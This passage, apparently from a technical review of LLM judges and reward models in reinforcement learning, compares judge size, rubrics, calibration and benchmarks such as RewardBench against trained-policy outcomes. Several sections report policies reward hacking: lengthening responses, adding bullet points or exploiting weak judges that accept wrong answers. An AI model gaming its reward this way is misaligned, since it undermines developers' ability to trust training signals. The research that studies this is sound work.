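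A policy does not take on every property of its judge. Samuel and colleagues trained their Norwegian policy with eight different judges to test whether the policy's fluency depended on the judge's. In the table, *understanding* is accuracy on Norwegian reading comprehension, and *generation* is how often a judge's own writing beat that of Llama 3.1 8B. *Fluency* is a scoring model's estimate of how natural and grammatical a text is.

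| Judge | Trained policy's fluency | Judge's fluency | Judge's understanding | Judge's generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9 | 62.8 | 86.4 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 92.2 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.1 | 39.0 | 89.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.9 | 43.2 | 91.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5 | 84.2 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.9 | 50.7 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.0 | 70.4 |
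| Mixtral 8x22B | 92.1 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 20.2 |

The judges' fluency ranged from 39.0% to 84.2% and the policies' only from 92.1% to 94.2%, with a correlation of 0.067 between the two. Percentages compress differences near the top of the scale, but the policies also varied much less on the scoring model's original scale, where they spanned 0.3 units and the judges spanned 2.1.

Samuel and colleagues also report no clear relation between the policies' fluency and the judges' other two scores. The figures in the table support this for understanding, where the correlation is 0.28, but not for generation, where it is 0.77. Judges that wrote better Norwegian overall may therefore have trained very slightly more fluent policies, but with eight judges, one policy each and a total range of two points, this could easily be chance.

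The scoring model is a reward model built on the same Norwegian base model as the policy, so it might favour the policy's style. As a check, five native speakers also compared responses. When they expressed a clear preference between two responses, the scoring model agreed with it 85.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the individual speakers did. The speakers also preferred the policy trained with Mistral Nemo as judge to Mistral Nemo itself in 91.8 per cent of direct comparisons for fluency. Human judgement therefore supports the finding that a policy can write much better than its judge, at least for Mistral Nemo.

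Samuel and colleagues attribute the result to the source of the training text. The policy had learned fluent Norwegian in pretraining, and RL trained it only on its own responses. The judge scored these responses, but the policy never trained on text the judge wrote. Training on text from other sources reduced fluency. The same model scored 85.7 for fluency when fine-tuned on machine-translated answers, and even a single pass over 1,000 translated examples before RL lowered the final score from 94.2 to 91.0.

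### Which of a judge's preferences reach the policy

A simplified model of the update makes this explanation more precise. Suppose training raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its advantage:

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where *r̄* is the average score. Let *q* be any measurable property of a response, such as its length. The average of *q* over the policy's responses then changes at the rate

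$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big) = \text{Cov}(q, r)$$

A judge therefore changes a property of the policy's responses only if those responses differ in it and the judge's scores rise or fall with it. The four sky explanations scored 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. If they were 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens long, the covariance between length and score would be 11, and the policy's responses would get longer. If all four were equally fluent, the covariance between fluency and score would be zero, whatever scores the judge gave.

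This fits the Norwegian result, where the policy's responses were nearly all fluent and the judge's criteria covered qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness but not fluency. Length changes easily because it varies widely between responses and often affects judges' scores. The formula describes only a tendency, because real networks share weights between responses and training on one property can also disturb others.

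Samuel and colleagues report only fluency for each judge, so the Norwegian experiment can't show that the choice of judge is unimportant in general. They expect the choice to affect other qualities, and they describe Mistral Nemo as a poor reward model compared with larger ones. All eight judges also understood Norwegian well, with scores of 86 to 92. If a judge could not follow the text, its ratings would be unrelated to the text's quality.

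If a judge gives every response the same score, its scores have zero covariance with any other quantity. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this failure in training a model to write plans. The reward combined a score for the plan's reasoning with whether the plan worked when executed. A prompted judge was a weak substitute for the trained reward model that scored reasoning when the judge's scores barely varied within a group, because the policy then learned only from whether the plan worked. The reward model had been trained on good reasoning paired with deliberately damaged versions for the same problem, so it had learned to make the distinctions that group-based training needs.

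### Judges that check a list of criteria

In *QUBRIC* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues at Amazon and Georgia Tech tested whether a judge needs to be large if it only has to apply a rubric. They rewrote open-ended requests into specific scenarios and had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write criteria for each. They preferred criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them. For a question about ice, a good criterion requires the response to attribute the expansion of freezing water to hydrogen bonding, so the judge only has to check whether that explanation is there. A criterion that required "a scientifically accurate explanation" would leave the judge to work out what is accurate.

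The judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately. The reward is

$$R = 0.3\,G + 0.7\,Q$$

where *G* is the weighted share of general criteria that the response meets, such as those on safety and formatting, and *Q* is the weighted share of criteria specific to the request. A response that meets all the general criteria and two thirds of the specific ones by weight earns 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with each of three judges, keeping the requests, rubrics and training settings the same. One judge, Anthropic's proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the finished policies.

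| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Legal reasoning (PLawBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policies trained with the different judges scored within two points of each other on every measure. The 32-billion-parameter judge's policy came first on two of the three, but the paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison, so the order means little. On the hard prompts, the policies gained only 1.8 to 3.3 points over the starting model.

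As grader, Sonnet ranked the policy it had trained last on both Arena-Hard measures and tied for last on legal reasoning, though it might have been expected to favour that policy. Zhang and colleagues found that Sonnet had rewarded longer responses during training and that more of the resulting policy's outputs reached the maximum length. Truncated answers may have lowered its scores, in which case the comparison reflects the length limit as much as the judge. Repeating the evaluation with a different grader would show whether Sonnet still favoured its own policy to some degree.

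*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has a similar design weakness. It trains policies with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and grades them with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. Higher grades for the policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B could reflect better training or preferences that the two GPT-OSS models share.

Changing the grader can affect scores more than changing the training judge. Zhang and colleagues graded their main experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic retired it, so they graded the judge comparison with Sonnet 4.6. On legal reasoning, the policy trained with their default judge gained 8.9 points over the starting model under Sonnet 4 but 4.2 under Sonnet 4.6. The policies trained with the three judges differed by only 1.5 points on the same benchmark.

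### Strict and lenient judges

Zhang and colleagues also compared judges with human annotators on 100 yes-or-no decisions about criteria. The annotators could see the judges' answers and reasoning, which may have influenced their own answers.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 |
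| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |

Although Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.6 made opposite kinds of mistakes as judges, they were right about equally often, and the policies trained with them turned out much alike. This is probably partly because GRPO cancels any leniency or strictness that applies equally to every response in a group. Leniency does harm when it is uneven, or when it is so great that the judge passes every response on every criterion and their rewards no longer differ.

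Zhang and colleagues reduced the second risk by training only on requests where the starting policy met between 20 and 50 per cent of the criteria. A judge can be somewhat too lenient or too strict on such requests without giving every response the same score. In their main experiments, removing this filter lowered the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts by 6.8 points, far more than any change of judge did.

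Explicit criteria also made judges agree more with one another. Zhang and colleagues measured how well four judges agreed with Sonnet 4, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.72 for criteria that contained the necessary knowledge and 0.61 for criteria that left the judge to supply it. All four judges agreed more with Sonnet 4 on the first kind, but only 59 of the 5,386 decisions involved the second kind.

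### A judge against an answer key

A judge that sees neither criteria nor a reference answer has to determine whether a response is right without them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested such judges on mathematics against a random reward and an answer key. The random reward matters especially for Qwen models, because earlier research found that they sometimes improve at mathematics under RL even when the rewards are meaningless.

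Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 competition problems for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each. Two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model assessed whether the final answer was correct. One was an ordinary judge, whose verdict was read from its next-token probabilities. The other was a *decision model* from their own company, FuturixAI, with an output layer trained to return probabilities over a set of options. Both judges received the options in both orders and wrote no reasoning.

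A judge is *calibrated* if about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are in fact correct. The researchers adjusted each judge's probability *p* with two constants:

$$r = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then left them unchanged. The values were 1.04 and −0.56 for the decision model, so a probability of 0.90 became a reward of 0.85. They were 0.72 and −0.80 for the ordinary judge, so the same probability became a reward of 0.69, which shows how overconfident that judge had been. The size of the rewards affects the update because the researchers used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

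The answer key graded all the policies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, so no judge influenced the results.

| Reward during training | Accuracy | Solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | 85.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% | 863 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 88.4% | 856 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 88.4% | 1,056 |
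| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 1,049 |

The policy trained with the decision model was as accurate as the one trained with the answer key, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of −1.75 to 1.50 points. Training with a random reward barely improved accuracy, so the improvement came from the information in the judge's scores. Both successful policies also learned to write longer solutions. The answer key doesn't reward length itself, so in this case longer responses were a sign of learning rather than exploitation, but a developer who saw only the judge's run could not have told which it was.

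The decision model gave better probabilities than the ordinary judge. On the policy's answers during training, the average gap between the decision model's stated probability and the rate of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. In groups with exactly one correct answer out of eight, the decision model ranked that answer first 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary judge.

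The policy trained with the more accurate judge was only 1.3 points more accurate, with a confidence interval of −0.5 to 3.1, and Agnihotri and Kapoor do not claim that either judge trains better than the other. They point out that in 57 per cent of groups the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so better ranking could not help there. In most of the remaining groups, the two judges ranked many of the answers the same way.

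The policy showed no sign of exploiting the judge during the 100 steps. The decision model's average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout. In Wang's runs on easier problems, by contrast, judges of up to 8 billion parameters accepted more and more wrong answers. The comparison suggests that a strong enough judge can work without a reference answer. It doesn't establish how strong the judge must be, because the judge here was about sixteen times the size of the policy and the studies also differ in models, problems and settings.

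### Where the judge fell behind

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that the starting model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The reward from the decision model now included partial credit. This model estimated which step contained the first error, and a failed solution earned more the later that error came. A third run gave full credit according to the answer key and used the decision model only for partial credit.

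| Reward on hard problems | MATH500 accuracy | Accuracy on its hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Decision model alone | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key alone | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key with partial credit | 75.7% | 52.1% |

Training with the decision model still improved the policy, but it scored 1.2 points below the policy trained with the answer key, a difference that is not statistically significant. Its accuracy on the training problems was also lower, and the judge's scores may explain why. The decision model gave these answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17 per cent were. With partial credit included, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. The answer key's rewards for correct and wrong answers differ by a full point, about three times as much, and under Dr. GRPO a smaller difference in reward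 produces a smaller update.

The two constants were fitted to answers of mixed difficulty and did not suit a set in which five answers in six were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting them on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but had not yet tried it. A policy trained on progressively harder problems would run into the same mismatch, even if the judge stayed the same.

In the third run, 42 to 51 per cent of groups contained no correct answer, and partial credit let the policy learn from them. That policy had the highest accuracy in the table, but its lead over the one trained with the answer key alone was well within the noise.

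These figures come from one run per reward. Grading the same saved model twice produced accuracies of 74.85 and 73.90, so one-point differences between rows deserve little weight. The researchers also have an interest in the decision model's success, but grading against an answer key makes the main result easy to check, and they have released the judge's weights.

### When a small judge was enough

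Together, these studies suggest that a judge can be smaller when the task gives it more help. Zhang and colleagues gave their judges detailed criteria, and a judge with 32 billion parameters matched one seven times larger. Guo and colleagues had each annotator choose the better summary without a list of criteria, and the largest annotator was clearly best. Wang's judges had no reference answer, and the larger judges within each model family were harder to exploit.

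*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an even smaller judge. With rubrics for science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised a policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts raised it to 0.594. The small judge's verdicts came from a classifier applied to its internal activations, so the two judges differed in method as well as size.

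In Zhang and colleagues' rubric experiments, Qwen3-235B wrote the criteria for every run, including the one with the 32-billion-parameter judge, and drew on answers from four strong models. The small judge was therefore applying knowledge that larger models had already put into the rubric. Using a small judge still saves compute, since a team writes each rubric once and uses it for every response, but the result doesn't show that a small model could both write the rubrics and apply them.

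Reference answers may work in the same way. Samuel and colleagues gave their judges a good English answer to every Norwegian prompt, so even the weakest judge had something to compare the response with. We can't tell from their results whether this made the judges interchangeable, because they report only one quality of the policy trained with each judge, and the judges weren't scoring that quality.

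Other evidence counts against the explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for every instruction, and the policies over-optimised almost as much as without one. The length of training may account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 steps of 128 requests, slightly less than one pass through their 8,000 requests, whereas the other runs lasted up to 1,200 steps. Three judges that look equivalent after 60 steps could still differ in how soon a policy learns to exploit them. The rubrics may also have differed in how much of the necessary knowledge they contained.

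Changing how the policy is trained can also compensate for a weak judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a policy of 0.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems, using judges of 1.5, 3 and 4 billion parameters. With a penalty on large gradients, a policy trained with a smaller judge performed as well as one trained with a stronger judge and no penalty. The penalty saved little time at this scale: training took 84 minutes with the penalty and the smallest judge, compared with 88 minutes with the largest judge and no penalty.

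These experiments don't establish how large a judge should be relative to the policy. Guo and colleagues' weakest annotator improved a larger policy, which shows that a judge doesn't have to be the bigger model. Wang tested one such pairing, with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and found no sign that the size difference itself had an effect. But that judge came from another model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so it was smaller but not clearly weaker. To separate the effects of judge size and the criteria, a study would have to train policies with a small and a large judge, each with and without the criteria, repeat every run, and continue long enough for over-optimisation to appear.

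## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Training a policy with every candidate reward model is slow. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 PPO runs that took two days each on 16 GPUs, whereas testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on its benchmark took about eight minutes. Developers therefore usually choose a reward model or judge by its benchmark score. This works only if the highest-scoring ones also produce the best policies.

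### How RewardBench works

RewardBench, from 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each of its 2,985 prompts has one *chosen* and one *rejected* response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, and others test whether the reward model can tell when a request should be refused. The reward model scores both responses and gets a point if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gets 50 per cent.

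The benchmark ignores the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, so a reward model that gives them 1.7 and 0.3 earns the same point as one that gives them 1.01 and 1.00. As a result, a reward model can get every pair right and still train a policy extremely slowly, as Razin and colleagues proved.

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is harder than the original RewardBench, and models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes one of these prompts only if it scores the right response highest. Random guessing would pass 25 per cent of them. A reward model that ranks the right response above any single wrong one 90 per cent of the time would pass only 73 per cent if its errors were independent.

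One part of RewardBench 2 measures gaps between scores, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and more credit if the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" could train a policy to answer "red" every time.

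On the same test, a judge can either pick the best of the four responses or rate each one from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several responses the same rating.

### Two warnings from 2024

Two studies from 2024 cast doubt on whether benchmark accuracy predicts how well the trained policy performs. Both used models that are now old, but later papers still cite their results.

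Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used PPO to train T5 policies of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They built separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied the models' accuracy by training them for anywhere from two to several thousand steps. They stopped a PPO run if the KL divergence passed a limit, and used three other reward models to score the results.

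| Task | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate ones led to overfitting. Reward variance is another possible explanation, but it fits only part of the data. With the smallest policy, the reward model that produced the best results gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Razin and colleagues' theory concerns the variance in rewards among responses to the same prompt, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

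The graders' limited accuracy weakens the finding. They were less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models in the experiment, and they were wrong on 22 to 30 per cent of their own test examples. Chen and colleagues also picked the best of many runs, which favours runs that did well by chance. The study is reasonable evidence that the most accurate reward model does not always train the best policy, but not that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

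In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold oracle, with the other nine as proxies. This gave 90 gold-proxy pairs but required training only ten policies with PPO.

They wanted to predict *policy regret*, the share of the possible improvement that a policy misses because it learned from a proxy. If *J*(π) is the average gold score of a policy's responses, the regret is

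$$\text{Regret} = \frac{\max J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max J(\pi') - \min J(\pi')}$$

where the maximum and minimum cover all policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model. Regret is 0 for the best such policy and 1 for the worst. Nobody can find the best possible policy, so Wen and colleagues used a substitute:

$$\text{Normalised drop ratio} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

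Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the policy trained on the proxy, and π* is a policy trained directly on the gold oracle with the same settings. A higher ratio is better, despite its name. If the starting model scores 1.0, the policy trained on the gold oracle 3.0 and the policy trained on the proxy 2.5, the ratio is 0.75, meaning the policy trained on the proxy improved by a quarter less than the one trained on the oracle.

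The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy on RewardBench's responses was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The ordinary correlations were 0.75 and 0.64, so accuracy accounted for somewhat more than half of the variation in the ratio under best-of-n and about two fifths under PPO. The rest was variation among reward models of similar accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a proxy's only errors were independent random noise. In that case, accuracy would settle the matter. With normally distributed scores and noise, their relationship is equivalent to

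$$\text{share of each proxy gain that is real} = \cos^2\big(180^\circ \times (1 - \text{accuracy})\big)$$

The share is 50 per cent at 75 per cent accuracy, 65 per cent at 80 per cent and 90 per cent at 90 per cent. Actual proxies departed from this curve. With one reward model as the gold oracle, the gold score hardly fell, however strong the best-of-n selection was. With another, it fell under nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Noise alone can't cause such a fall, so these proxies must have had systematic errors that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

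The ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in how many labels the researchers had flipped. In practice, developers choose among reward models that differ in many more ways, so accuracy may predict even less.

### Good selectors and poor teachers

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 against both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The seven tests included mathematics, coding and factual questions, and the correlation between benchmark score and test results was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had already reported that its scores correlated positively with best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

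The RL experiments used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-n and PPO columns give average test results.

| Reward models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 76–86 | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 87–88 | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
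| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89 | 70–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, with flipped labels | 22–68 | 6–41 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on both benchmarks and were the best selectors, but policies trained with them improved by less than two and a half points. Nine reward models with lower scores each raised policy performance by at least five points.

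Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is 0.72. Without the three models that Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled by flipping labels, it is −0.72. For best-of-n, the correlation among the remaining 14 is 0.65. A developer choosing among these 14 for PPO would have done better with the lowest-scoring model than the highest-scoring one, because the highest-scoring models did not match the policy.

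Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. Sharing a pretrained model was not enough for Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model but differ in their later training. The researchers advise copying the data and settings behind a high-scoring reward model and applying them to one's own model, rather than downloading the reward model.

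This evidence comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models, though the gap remained when the researchers repeated those runs with a weaker KL penalty. A mismatch doesn't always prevent learning, since Razin and colleagues' Pythia policies improved with reward models built on Llama and Gemma. However, that experiment had no matching reward model for comparison.

The nine matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, while their policies finished within 1.2 points of each other. Above a fairly low threshold, higher accuracy did not seem to improve the policy. But Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which would hide any later decline. Accuracy could still have affected how long a policy could train before it got worse.

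Other comparisons also found that benchmark scores poorly predict the trained policy's performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of the top reward models and the performance of policies trained with them. Those policies learned by DPO from a fixed set of responses, so the result isn't direct evidence about online RL. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but a higher score did not reliably produce a better Arena-Hard result. The reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more than its benchmark score. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, reward scores rose mainly because the policy's responses got longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

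A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict the trained policy a little better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. These correlations are imprecise, because all the published values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they come from ranking six reward models.

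### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a judge trained to reason before giving its verdict. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved from 53.9 to 59.1 on an average of eight tests, while the results of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

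The researchers looked for the cause in the judges' explanations. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response sympathises and offers advice in a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that picks the sympathetic response because of its bullet points still earns full marks on a benchmark, but a policy trained by that judge can earn high scores by adding bullet points to anything.

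Lai and colleagues use the term *spurious correctness* for cases where a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation gave the same main reason. On RewardBench 2, 37 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 20 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. Across several judges, ordinary accuracy correlated with the results of the policies trained with them at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts with both the right answer and the right reason correlated with those results at 0.92 to 0.96.

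The contrast between the two measures depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Two of those six had also been trained with a reward based on the stricter measure. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide in this experiment except for RRM-32B, which was often right for the wrong reasons, and developers most need a warning about judges like that.

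The check assumes that a judge's written explanation gives the actual reason for its verdict. It also counts a valid reason as a failure if it differs from the reference explanation. Lai and colleagues argue that such cases are rare, because strong models mostly agreed with the reference explanations.

### Scores from 0 to 10 against true or false

The same judge can give more or less useful feedback depending on the form of its answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) tests this with two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers trained each policy with GRPO on medical or science questions and tested it on two benchmarks in the same field, which gives 16 comparisons for each change to the judge's instructions.

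Each question came with a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. Scoring from 0 to 10 produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce 10 or more out of 16 about 23 per cent of the time, and 7 or more out of 8 about 4 per cent of the time. The evidence is therefore weak overall and more convincing for the stronger judge, but the comparisons are not independent, because each trained policy appears in two of them. Most of the differences were also small, and the largest with GPT-OSS-20B was a rise from 0.557 to 0.589.

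The researchers measured the judges' accuracy separately, against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Scoring from 0 to 10 made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four settings, although the policies trained with it benefited most from this scoring. Scoring made the smaller judge more accurate in three settings, but the policies trained with it did better in only three of eight comparisons.

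Accuracy was calculated differently for each format. A true-or-false verdict was either right or wrong, while a score could earn partial credit, so a 7 counted as 90 per cent right when the stronger models averaged 8. This could account for a small difference in accuracy between the formats. It is therefore safer to conclude that scores did not consistently improve accuracy than that they reduced it.

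### Tied rewards

The researchers' explanation for the better policies is that scores produce fewer ties. With five equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six different rewards, while scores from 0 to 10 allow 51. In the paper's example, a group of eight responses earns 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the six equal rewards account for

$$\frac{6 \times 5}{2} = 15$$

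of them, so 54 per cent of the pairs tie. Under GRPO, each response that earned 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.47, the 0.6 gets −0.28 and the 0 gets −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but nothing about which of the six is best.

Scores reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field. They also reduced the share of groups with eight identical rewards in seven of those combinations.

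Another result in the same paper suggests that ties are not the full explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B gave only true-or-false verdicts while training Qwen3-1.7B on medicine, 69 per cent of pairs tied and 39 per cent of groups had identical rewards. When it wrote a critique before each verdict, the figures were 35 and 6 per cent. Yet the policies performed almost identically, scoring 0.262 and 0.261 on one medical benchmark and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. The tie rates come from a single run of each kind, but a third of the groups had lost their training signal with no measurable harm. Scores from 0 to 10 were also more consistent across repeated assessments in seven of eight settings, which may have helped.

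The order of verdict and critique also mattered. In 12 of 16 comparisons, policies did best or joint best when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. The researchers suggest that writing a poor critique first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. But a critique written after the verdict can't change it, so any advantage over verdicts without critiques must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

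In one test, less accurate judging went with worse training results. Asking the judge to assess all the criteria in one call saves many calls, but it reduced accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria early or in the middle of the list. On science questions, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 5 to 25 per cent for one policy and from 3 to 34 per cent for the other.

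GPT-OSS-120B graded every policy and was also one of the three models that defined accuracy. Any bias it has would affect both the accuracy scores and the policy grades, which should have made them agree more closely than they did.

### Is accuracy unimportant, or measured on the wrong responses?

The data suggest that accuracy matters but that benchmarks measure it on responses unlike the ones that determine how training turns out. These results could also mean that accuracy hardly matters, but the data support that explanation less well.

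Two experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy affects the trained policy. The worst of Malik and colleagues' spoiled reward models lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the reward models were otherwise alike, accuracy had a clearly positive correlation with results.

Wen and colleagues then ranked many responses to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen response was middling and the rejected one poor. For PPO, it did so when the chosen response was among the top ones and the rejected one middling. PPO moves the policy further, so the policy soon stops writing poor responses, and the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. A benchmark that pairs right responses with obviously wrong ones therefore tests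 a skill that matters mostly early in PPO training.

Taking the test responses from the policy's starting model isn't enough to make a benchmark predictive. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's own responses with the starting model's, the rank correlation barely changed for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. Razin and colleagues also found that accuracy on the starting policy's responses was a poor predictor by itself. The starting model rarely writes the kind of response the policy will write after hundreds of updates.

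Accuracy also omits some information no matter which responses are tested, such as the size of the gaps between scores and the reasons behind a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges agreed with the gold oracle to nearly the same degree but trained very different policies. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

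A developer could build a more relevant test by sampling many responses from the policy, keeping those that the candidate reward models score highest, and asking people to compare them. Training would reinforce these responses first. People would have to label new responses as the policy changed. None of these studies tried choosing a reward model this way.

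## Reports from training runs and released models

A benchmark tests a reward model or judge before it is used to train a policy. Reports from training runs can show what the benchmark missed, because developers test the finished policy on tasks that the reward did not cover. These reports are less useful for identifying causes, since developers usually change several things at once and rarely repeat a run.

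### A judge-trained model that stopped translating into English

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon, a model from the Indian company Gnani.AI. Evon has about 32 billion parameters and works in English and eight Indian languages. Gnani trained the released version with RL on tasks that a program could check. In an unreleased research branch, the reward came mainly from a judge.

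Raj and colleagues built their judge from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. Most of its training examples were pairs of responses in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, with preference labels from Gemini Flash, another Google model. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. They had not checked it against the preferences of speakers of these languages.

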